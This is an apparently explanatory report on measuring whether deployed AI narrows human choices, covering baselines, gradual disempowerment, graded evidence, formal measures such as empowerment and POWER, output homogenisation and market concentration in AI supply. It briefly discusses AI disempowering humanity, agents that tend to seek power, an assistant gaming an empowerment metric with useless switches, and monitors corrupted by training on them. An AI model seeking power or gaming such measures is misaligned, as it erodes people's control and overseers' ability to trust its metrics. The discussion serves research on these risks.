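# Measuring whether deployed AI narrows human choices: indicators and evidence

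## What counts as an option, and how a loss is established

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical scans, write software and draft contracts. Researchers disagree about whether the spread of these systems leaves people and organisations with more choices or fewer. This is hard to settle because nobody collects statistics on choices themselves.

Suppose the clinic takes breast X-rays. It can buy scan-reading software from any of three suppliers, or its radiologists can read the scans unaided. The clinic can lose these four options in different ways. The suppliers may merge into one. The clinic's records may be so closely tied to one supplier's system that it can't afford to move them. Its radiologists may get so little practice that they can no longer read scans safely on their own. Or they may remain competent but sign whatever the system produces without reading the scan themselves.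 The clinic may also stop hiring junior readers, which takes a choice away from people outside the clinic.

The hypothetical merger resembles real purchases by RadNet, a US company that runs imaging centres and owns a software subsidiary called DeepHealth. AuntMinnie's *RadNet subsidiary DeepHealth acquires iCAD* reported the purchase of a breast-imaging developer with software at more than 1,500 healthcare locations. AuntMinnieEurope's *DeepHealth acquires U.K.-based AI vendor Kheiron* described the purchase of a British maker of mammogram-reading software as a major consolidation of the sector. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported that in March 2026 RadNet bought Gleamer, a Paris company with more than 700 customer contracts in 44 countries. According to DeepHealth, Gleamer had launched its mammography product only in 2025. Three developers of such software now have one owner. These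 purchases do not by themselves show that any clinic is worse off, because DeepHealth may keep selling all three products and a clinic may find rivals elsewhere.

### Options, option sets and baselines

An option is something a person or organisation could actually do, given their money, time, skill and information. The option set is all the options open to them at a given moment. Changing suppliers is not an option for a clinic that is free to switch but cannot afford to. Similarly, a radiologist may have the right to overrule the software, but doing so is not a real option if they can no longer tell when it is wrong.

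Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, similarly define agency as the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. A person can lose any one of these while keeping the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of extreme risks, applies this idea to whole societies, where people might keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Loss is hard to measure because options that exist on paper are much easier to count than options people can use. Researchers can easily find a list of suppliers, but they can learn whether a given clinic could change supplier within three months only by asking or by watching a clinic try.

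Establishing a loss also requires a baseline, which is the set of options people would have had without the AI deployment. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) builds this into its definition of disempowerment, which compares what a person achieves alongside an AI adviser with what the same person could have attained alone.

The baseline is the set of options people would have had without the deployment, which may differ from what they had in the past. If the clinic's radiologists were about to retire anyway, the clinic might have lost unaided reading even without AI, and comparing this year with five years ago would wrongly attribute that loss to the software. The result also depends on which deployment the baseline excludes. Without any scan-reading software, the clinic would have had one option, its own radiologists. After the merger it has two, so AI has widened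 its option set. But if the three suppliers had stayed separate, it would have had four, so the merger has narrowed the set. Both comparisons are correct, and people who disagree about "the effect of AI" are often using different baselines.

If the radiologists then lose their skill, the clinic again has only one way to read scans, as it did before AI, but a company now owns it and can raise the price or withdraw the product. Counting options doesn't capture this difference, which is one reason mathematical measures of choice go beyond counting.

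### Chosen, imposed and reversible losses

People often give up options for good reasons. A clinic that drops two suppliers it never liked has fewer options but no cause for complaint. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, takes an example from the philosopher Amy Allen in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players, but it would be wrong to call them disempowered. A narrowing is imposed when people would have kept an option and something outside their control took it away, as when suppliers merge or an insurer refuses to pay for scans that no software has read.

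Many cases fall between free choice and compulsion. A clinic may adopt AI because its competitors read scans at half the cost. Nobody forced it to, but it might have closed if it had kept reading scans without AI. A signed contract is therefore weak evidence of free choice, and it helps to ask what would have happened to a clinic that refused.

For individuals, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, offers a scale that separates ordinary use from more worrying use. At the lowest level, AI is one tool among many and the user functions normally without it. At the moderate level, the user has difficulty functioning without AI, routes many problems through it and feels distress when it is unavailable. Heavy use alone does not put someone at the moderate level. A translator who runs every draft through a chatbot but could stop tomorrow still has the option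 of working without it.

How much a loss matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. A clinic can wait out a bad contract, but it can recover unaided reading only if somebody is left who can teach it, and that takes years. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in the RAND study *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, point to theories in which human decision-making erodes past a threshold, after which the skills, institutions and political standing needed to reclaim it may no longer exist. They advise organisations to test whether they could restore human decisions, and to keep up the expertise to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise treats permanence as a separate condition, requiring that people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Two clinics with identical options today can therefore be in very different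 positions if one still trains readers and the other has stopped.

### Where the worry comes from

Much of the current interest in measuring such losses goes back to a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. *Gradual Disempowerment* hypothesizes that humans could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in social institutions, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans it.

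Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well. This is partly because people explicitly influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but the paper puts more weight on an implicit reason, the systems' dependence on human labour and thought. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does the work, income stops flowing mainly to workers, and they lose influence as consumers too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens. Losses of human influence in one system then spread to the others, because companies can use economic power to shape laws and public opinion.

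Competition drives the process, because firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not. The clinic faces the same dilemma on a smaller scale. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds that early adopters experience success rather than disempowerment, which encourages their competitors to follow. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* quoting one researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem."

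Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay wealthy while their share of economic influence shrinks. Relative disempowerment is hard for statisticians to detect because output and living standards could both look healthy throughout.

These scenarios are disputed forecasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of them, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. 80,000 Hours lists further reasons for doubt: advanced AI might help people manage the transition, or disempowerment might be a problem without being a catastrophe. Researchers can measure lost options without settling this dispute, because whether a clinic can read its own scans, for example, does not depend on whether the forecasts are right.

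Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the scale of AI spending that no human supervises. Their cultural indicators include the share of widely consumed content that humans create, and they propose the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand the law. They admit that many of these societal systems offer no outside reference point for judging the numbers. In April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux wrote that there were still no widely accepted metrics, and Bengio and colleagues found that researchers lack methods for detecting the combined effect of many small losses of autonomy.

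A further difficulty with these indicators is that several are shares, so the human share of decisions must fall when AI's share rises, even if people have more options than ever. Bales distinguishes power over others, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from power to act, which is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Domination by definition leaves the dominated party worse off, but one party can gain power to act without another losing it. A researcher who develops a cure for cancer gains wealth and the power that comes with it, while patients gain health and can do more as well. Option sets describe power to act, so AI can become far more capable without anyone's options shrinking. The shares are still worth watching because, as Bales also notes, gaining power can deprive others when it means acquiring something scarce, such as land or easily mined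 resources.

### Why adoption figures are not enough

David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised a more general objection in a post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. He wrote that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many would be pleased with the work it did for them. The objection is relevant to public dashboards such as *Tracking AI Influence*, which gathers indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and social life as signs of gradual disempowerment.

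An adoption rate doesn't show whether a clinic could still work without AI. Suppose two clinics run every scan through AI, so both have an adoption rate of 100%. In one, the radiologists form their own view first and could switch the software off next week, while in the other, nobody has read a scan without it for years.

Krueger proposes adding other evidence to the adoption figures. Researchers can interview people who use AI in a given job, or ask them whether they feel disempowered. They can check how well people predict what a system will do, since a person who cannot foresee its behaviour has little real control. They can also test for rubber-stamping by planting cases that a human overseer ought to flag and counting how many get through. A commenter on the post objected that such tests favour failures that are easy to stage and miss institutional ones, such as an overseer who spots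 the problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability. Even so, planting such cases would distinguish Krueger's two kinds of use far better than any adoption rate.

Adoption figures also don't show when people gain options they didn't have before. With AI, a tenant can get a translation of a lease written in a language they don't read, a shopkeeper can build a simple program without hiring a developer, and someone who faces a debt claim and can't afford a lawyer can at least find out what the letter means. A remote clinic with no radiologist can get a first reading of its scans. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can make complex topics in medicine and public health more accessible, and that specialist chatbots bring small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression, helped by their round-the-clock availability.

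These gains have to pass the same test as the losses. Bengio and colleagues also describe AI systems that introduce subtle errors or favour a user's stated preferences over the facts, and a tenant who cannot check a legal answer has less of an option than it seems. The people who gain may also be different from those who lose. According to research they cite, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. If a tenant gains access to translation and a translator loses a customer, adding the gain and loss together would hide both changes.

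### Grading the evidence

A statistic cited as evidence that AI has narrowed someone's choices may not reliably measure the loss, or something other than AI may have caused the loss. Each kind of evidence therefore gets one grade for measurement and another for attribution.

Whether a loss of options can be attributed to AI depends mostly on how researchers made their comparison. In a randomised trial, they choose who gets the AI by lottery, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. In a natural experiment, an outside event such as a ban or an outage determines who has the AI, and researchers compare the people it affected with similar people it did not. A before-and-after comparison tracks one group as AI arrives, with no second group to show what would have happened anyway.

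| Grade | Measurement: does the number follow the loss? | Attribution: did AI cause the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | It records directly whether people can use the option, usually by having them try | A randomised trial, or a natural experiment with a convincing comparison group |
| Partial | It tends to move with the loss, but misses part of it or also moves for other reasons | A before-and-after comparison in which the timing fits, or a comparison of groups that may have differed from the start |
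| Poor | It can rise or fall while nobody's options change | A correlation at one point in time, or a trend with many possible causes |

Bengio and colleagues describe a clinical study that tested how well clinicians detected tumours without AI, three months after AI support was introduced. They report that detection had fallen by 6%. This is a good measure because working without AI is the option in question, so the test measures its loss almost directly. The number of companies selling scan-reading software is a partial measure. It reflects mergers, but not the cost of switching or whether a clinic can manage without the software. The share of US workers who use general-purpose AI is a poor measure. It rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025, but that could happen whether options grew, shrank or stayed the same.

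The tumour study is weaker on attribution and gets a partial grade, because it is a before-and-after comparison and caseloads or staffing may have changed in the same months. A survey of 666 people, also in Bengio and colleagues, found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. Its attribution is poor because people who dislike effortful thinking may turn to AI more. A randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions gets a good grade. Participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. Those who thought well of AI also corrected less, but researchers can't randomly assign attitudes, so the good grade covers only the finding on effort. That finding concerns what makes people defer to AI once it is present, which is narrower than showing that AI took an option away.

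A finding of no change also needs grading. Two national studies, one from Denmark and one from the United States, found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Other research that Bengio and colleagues cite found that employment in AI-exposed US jobs declined for younger workers but held steady or rose for older ones. Total employment is only a partial measure of workers' options, because gains for older workers can offset losses for younger ones.

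## Formal measures of how much choice a person has

Comparing a clinic's options before and after a merger is easy when one set of options contains the other. It is harder when the clinic loses one option and gains a different one, or when two people have entirely different options. Economists, and later researchers in robotics and AI, have proposed numerical measures for such comparisons, ranging from a simple count of options to an average over everything a person might want.

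### Counting options

The simplest measure of an option set A is the number of options in it, written |A|. In the earlier clinic example, the merger cut |A| from 4 to 2.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that ranking sets by their number of options follows from three assumptions, each plausible by itself. First, any two sets containing one option each offer the same freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose. Second, having two options offers more freedom than having only one of them. Third, if two sets both lack an option, adding it to both does not change which set offers more freedom or whether they tie.

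The proof starts with the sets {a} and {b}, which tie. Adding c to each leaves {a, c} and {b, c} tied, and repeating this step shows that any two sets of equal size tie. Because {a, b} offers more than {a}, adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} offers more than {a, c}, and so on for larger sets. Counting options is therefore the only ranking that satisfies all three assumptions.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting options "naive", and the third assumption seems to be the weak one. Suppose one clinic has only a program called X, and another has only its radiologists, so they tie with one option each. A reseller then offers both clinics a renamed copy of X. By the third assumption they still tie, with two options each, even though the first clinic can choose only between two copies of the same program.

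The economist Amartya Sen objected that freedom also depends on how good the options are. On a simple count, a choice among three dreadful things offers as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones, and a supplier whose software misses half of all tumours adds as much freedom as a reliable one. One fix is to count only options that somebody could reasonably want, but then someone has to judge what is reasonable. Bales makes a judgement of this kind when he focuses on one part of power to act, the capacity to build a flourishing life. The theory also starts from a given list of alternatives, as Ryan (2012) states in lecture slides, so it can't show whether a clinic could actually change suppliers.

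### Variety

Measures of variety take account of how options are spread out. The best known is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people who take option i, and the result is in bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives an "effective number" of options, which is the number of equally popular options that would produce the same entropy. If four suppliers each have a quarter of the clinics, H is 2 bits and the effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, H is 1.36 bits and the effective number is about 2.6. (The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration also works from shares, but squares them.)

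Entropy accounts for near-duplicates only if someone has already grouped them together. Average distance doesn't require this grouping. Researchers give each pair of options a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), then take the mean over all pairs. For texts, they usually use a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and then calculate how closely two lists match.

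An average can mislead, however. Suppose a clinic can use program X or its radiologists, which are 0.9 apart. It then gains the rebadged copy of X, which is 0.05 from the original and 0.9 from the radiologists. The average distance between options falls from 0.9 to 0.62, although the clinic has lost no options.

A more serious problem is that researchers usually measure variety in what people choose or produce, which can differ from variety in what they could choose. If 80% of diners order soup, the entropy of their orders is low, but the menu may not have shrunk.

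### Evidence on variety in writing, model output and science

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned 293 people to write an eight-sentence story without AI, with access to one story idea from GPT-4, or with access to up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had used AI. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was) by 9.0%. The less creative writers gained the most.

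The stories also became more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. These shifts are small, but the scores of stories by unaided writers spanned only 8.1 points.

No writer lost an option in this experiment. Those with access to AI could ignore it, and 88.4% of them requested at least one idea. Any loss would fall on readers, who would find a narrower range of stories if everybody used AI this way. The study gets a good grade for attribution because it assigned writers at random. It measures readers' choice only in part, because similarity among a few hundred short stories is a rough guide to what a reader can find in a bookshop.

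*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, also found that people working with AI produced ideas that were about 0.86 standard deviations less diverse, but it pooled only six effect sizes. Other experiments suggest that the loss depends on how people use the AI. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, variety shrank when AI supplied the ideas but not when people supplied them and AI polished the wording.

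*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) ran a modified version of Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which the ideas came from AI playing a range of characters. It found no significant rise in similarity. The estimates are imprecise because the sample was only 97 stories, but the upper ends of their 95% ranges, roughly 0.5 and 0.6 points, are below the original effects.

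AI output tends to be less varied than human output. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets of ideas from people and from the older models GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found the AI ideas less diverse in all 32 comparisons. People could restore some variety by using several AI systems if the systems differed enough from one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models give similar answers by asking each of 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times per question. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the Qwen model produced the same one word for word.

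Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pointed out that two answers to one question will share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of such pairs already exceeded a similarity of 0.8. The pairs in the original study by Jiang and colleagues exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But nobody had collected people's answers to the same questions, so the study can't show that models are more alike than people are. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with random pairs of answers to different questions, which they describe as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline.

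The two teams also disagree about metaphors for time. When Jiang and colleagues asked models for one, the answers formed two visible groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, and the river appeared in 80.5% of them. The weaver, at 13.6%, came fourth, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and there were many rarer images. The effective number of images was 6.23 when they counted every comparison in answers that offered several, but 1.86 among the 617 answers that gave only one.

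Rare answers matter more to a user's options than the exact number does. Models already give some rare answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied ones. Users who know to ask for them have options that users who accept the first answer never see. The Hivemind evidence is therefore only a partial measure of lost options, and without a human comparison it is weak evidence that AI caused the loss.

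*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. The study used embeddings to map the papers so that related ones lay close together, then measured how much ground a batch of papers covered. AI-assisted papers covered 4.63% less ground than other papers and had lower entropy, apparently because AI users favour topics with plentiful data. But scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as non-users and received almost five times as many citations.

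*When AI Meets Science* (2026) found a similar pattern. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share of papers 20 percentage points higher among AI papers than among others. Papers that used other methods showed no such concentration, so reliance on technical methods alone does not explain the narrowness.

Both studies compare papers that use AI with papers that do not. Neither shows that science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics than it would have without AI. The AI papers in the *Nature* study make up 0.75% of the total, and adding papers on a narrow range of topics doesn't remove papers on other topics. Overall coverage would shrink only if AI drew scientists away from neglected topics that they would otherwise have studied. The difference between the two groups can be only partly attributed to AI, because AI users may have differed from other scientists from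 the start. Topic range is also a poor measure of scientists' options, since a scientist who chooses a topic because it has plenty of data may remain free to study something else.

One natural experiment points the other way. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold2. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15% to 40%, relative to proteins that already had one. It found no sign so far of a similar rise in early-stage drug development. The sudden release and the comparison group support a good grade for attribution. Measurement is partial because the study tracked which proteins scientists worked on, rather than which ones they could have studied, though a free structure plausibly makes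 a neglected protein more practical to study. The finding may differ from the *Nature* result because AlphaFold2 supplied missing data, whereas many other AI tools work best where data are already plentiful.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a different approach in 2005, which starts from what an agent's actions can change. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes their description of empowerment as "how much control or influence" an agent has. In its simplest form, the formula is:

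E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the state of the world afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. The mutual information I(A; S′) is how much an observer who sees only the outcome learns about which action produced it. Empowerment concerns what a person could do, so it uses the probabilities p(a) that make I(A; S′) largest, even if the person never behaves that way.

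Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Suppose a person has four buttons, each of which reliably produces a different outcome. Once we know which button was pressed, no uncertainty about the outcome remains, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when the person presses all four equally often, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Eight buttons with eight reliable outcomes give log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of outcomes within reach, so the clinic lost one bit when the merger cut its options from four to two.

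Empowerment is lower when controls are unreliable. If two buttons each produce the intended outcome 90% of the time and the other outcome 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If both buttons produce either outcome at random, it is zero. It is also zero for four buttons that all do the same thing, which solves the duplicate problem as long as somebody has decided which outcomes count as different.

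The formula's main weakness is that it leaves out the person's goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a person with four possible goals and three moves. One assistant offers seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives eight options per move and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits over three moves. Another assistant offers controls that let the person achieve any of the four goals with certainty, but these allow only 13 distinguishable courses of events, or 3.70 bits. An assistant trained to maximise empowerment would therefore provide the useless switches.

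### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put goals into the formula. They were studying whether AI agents tend to seek power, but their measure, POWER, can be applied to any decision-maker. It is the average, over many possible goals, of how well someone could do from their present situation:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

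Here s is the person's current situation, and R is a goal that assigns a score to every situation, in this example between 0 and 1. V\*(s) is the highest total score that anyone pursuing R could obtain from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, gives later scores less weight. Subtracting R(s) excludes the score of the current situation, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average score per step.

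If each outcome's score under a goal is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a person stuck with one outcome forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single score. With two outcomes to choose from permanently, POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two scores. It is 4/5 with four outcomes and 8/9 with eight. The merger lowered the clinic's POWER from 0.80 to 0.67.

POWER also partly answers Sen's objection. An option that scores badly under almost every goal adds little to POWER, because it is rarely the best one available. A near-duplicate also adds little if it scores about the same as the original under every goal.

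These results depend on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues show that if the goals reward only a dead end, that dead end has the highest possible POWER. For the clinic, unaided reading is worth almost nothing if low cost is the only goal, but a great deal if the goals include staying open during a software outage. Someone has to choose the goals and their weights, so people with different priorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same merger.

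### The unexplained remote control

In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, Krueger suggested trying empowerment and POWER as measures, but warned that neither is necessarily a suitable target for an AI system to maximise. His example is an AI that gives someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons, so that the person has enormous influence in principle but almost no usable choice.

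Suppose the remote has eight unlabelled buttons, each with a different and certain outcome. Counting gives 8, empowerment is 3 bits, and POWER is 8/9, because V\* is the score of a person who always finds the best button. But someone who wants one particular outcome has only a one-in-eight chance of getting it with a single press. Pressing a button at random gives an average score of 1/2, the same as the POWER of a person who is stuck with a single outcome.

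The person may be able to learn what the buttons do. If every press is harmless and reversible, an afternoon of experiments would make the remote useful, but experimenting is too dangerous if some buttons cause permanent damage.

Researchers have proposed several ways to include the user's knowledge. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the agent must be able to sense its own influence, and that an estimate based on its picture of the world is only as good as that picture. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, which depends on how the world works, from subjective empowerment, which depends on what the agent believes. Subjective empowerment is zero if the user thinks any button might equally well do anything, but it is 3 bits if the user trusts a set of wrong labels, even though no button then does what the user expects. The paper offers no way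 to calculate "true" empowerment, meaning what the agent can actually do, which is the quantity that matters.

*A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* reports a game experiment in which players' sense of control diverged from a mutual-information measure, so people's reports of how much control they feel are also not conclusive evidence of how much choice they have.

A more promising approach is to measure how likely the person is to reach each goal, given how they would really behave. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of this kind by Heitzig and Potham. In its simplest form, it adds up the chances of success across goals and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. With the unexplained remote, the person has a one-in-eight chance of reaching each of eight goals, so the sum is 1 and the result is zero bits. With correct labels, each chance is 1, so the sum is 8 and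 the result is 3 bits. The full version gives extra weight to reliable success.

### What the measures require in practice

All four measures are easy to calculate for imaginary buttons, but applying them to a clinic or a chatbot user would require data that few organisations collect.

| Measure | Data needed in the field |
|---|---|
| Counting | A list of options that people can really use, checked by having some of them try |
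| Variety | The share of people using each option, or a sample of their work, plus a matched sample from people without AI |
| Empowerment | How often each outcome follows each action, including actions people rarely take, and an agreed list of distinct outcomes |
| POWER | The same information, plus a list of goals with weights and the best achievable result for each |

The effects of rare actions are especially hard to estimate. For example, few clinics change supplier in a given year, so there is little evidence about what happens to those that do.

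In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated empowerment from human behaviour in a video game. They let 26 children and 24 adults explore a simplified game similar to Minecraft for up to 20 minutes, with no stated objective. The game recorded every move, on average over 1,300 per child and 2,700 per adult. For each situation, the researchers counted which actions had led to which results and calculated the mutual information between actions and results. Players with higher empowerment also reached more of the game's milestones.

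Even with so many recorded moves, the researchers had to merge similar situations to have enough data, and they warn that the results depend on how they merged them. They also treated actions a player had never tried as having unpredictable results, which lowers the score. The estimate therefore measures the influence a player has experienced. This works for the remote control, because a button nobody has pressed does not raise the score. But it would undercount the options of a radiologist who could read scans unaided and hasn't needed to. The study did not compare people with and without an AI assistant, so it offers a method but no evidence about AI's effect.

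*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for programmers designed using empowerment. It completes code that is easy to predict and stops when the programmer reaches a real decision. The 18 participants in a user study preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. These results show that people liked the assistant, but the study did not report participants' empowerment in bits or test what they could do without the assistant.

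An assistant that helps one person can also leave another with less choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite simulations in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of environments. Researchers can miss such effects if they measure only the person being helped and not the people nearby. They also need separate coalition measures for what people can achieve only by acting together.

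For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a monitor that works from interaction logs. It compares how often users reach their goals with how often they would by chance. Suppose users have eight possible goals and each session satisfies one of them on average, so the chance rate is one in eight. If users reach their goal 80% of the time, the formula gives 1.72 bits. At 40% it gives 0.34 bits, and at the chance rate it gives zero. The figure rises again when success falls below chance, so anyone using the monitor must also check the success rate.

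This measure is closer to usable choice than a count of features, but logs rarely record what the user wanted. Companies would have to ask users or infer their goals from the conversation, and the result would cover only the goals on the researchers' list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training a system on its own score, because that would corrupt the measurement.

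## Market concentration in AI supply

Economists have long used market shares to measure market concentration, the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of a market. If one company sells most of the AI that people use, its customers may have no other supplier to switch to. Market shares are also much easier to find than the data needed to calculate empowerment or POWER.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

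The usual indicator is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the suppliers in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four suppliers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, their squared shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 3,000. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny suppliers scores close to zero.

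Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In this example it is 3.3, so the four suppliers are about as concentrated as three equal ones. Because the HHI squares market shares, it gives large suppliers more weight than entropy does. In the earlier example of one supplier with 70% and three with 10% each, entropy gave an effective number of 2.6, but the HHI is 5,200, which corresponds to 1.9 equal-sized firms.

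The HHI divided by 10,000 is the chance that two randomly chosen sales went to the same supplier. With an HHI of 3,000, that chance is 30%.

When two suppliers merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their percentage shares. If the suppliers with 20% and 10% merged, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400. Under the December 2023 merger guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and a rise of more than 100 as significant. US authorities presume a merger is illegal if both thresholds are exceeded (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2010 guidelines set the thresholds at 2,500 and 200. An HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal-sized firms, and 1,800 to about 5.6. The presumption applies only to mergers, so a market can score far above 1,800 without anyone having broken the law.

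### From AI models to minerals

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for each layer of AI supply, from the models that customers use to the minerals in the chips. The figures are for July 2026.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
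| Chip-design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Three companies make all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Akimitsu gives no index for AI processors, but one company supplies about 86% of them. That share alone would contribute nearly 7,400 (86²) to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of companies' squared market shares.

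For minerals, Akimitsu uses countries' shares instead of companies', because a government can stop all its companies' exports at once. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, so gallium's concentration index is 9,804.

The numbers vary in quality. Akimitsu took the model figure from usage on a single platform and the cloud figure from revenue, and several of the chip figures are analysts' estimates. Where a source reported small suppliers only as a combined total, Akimitsu left out their squared shares, so the true index may be slightly higher. The effect is small for packaging, where the reported index of 8,100 is 90² and would rise only to 8,200 if a single rival held the remaining 10%.

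The main risk to buyers from concentration in these upstream layers is a loss of supply rather than higher prices, because the inputs are often a tiny part of the final cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise that cost by 0.1%. But without gallium, the manufacturer couldn't make the chip. An AI customer who watched only prices might therefore get no warning before the supply stopped.

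### Conflicting figures for the model market

Akimitsu's finding that the model layer is the least concentrated conflicts with Du's (2026) estimates. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the HHI for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

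Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, which is correct only under the old thresholds. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of concentration in blockchain records, reports that the 2010 guidelines classed scores from 1,500 to 2,500 as moderate. Du's score of 2,086 counts as highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines and is almost twice Akimitsu's figure.

Part of the gap comes from the data. Du had no record of how much each supplier sold and estimated market shares from indirect evidence. Akimitsu used recorded activity from 20 July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to hundreds of models from different developers.

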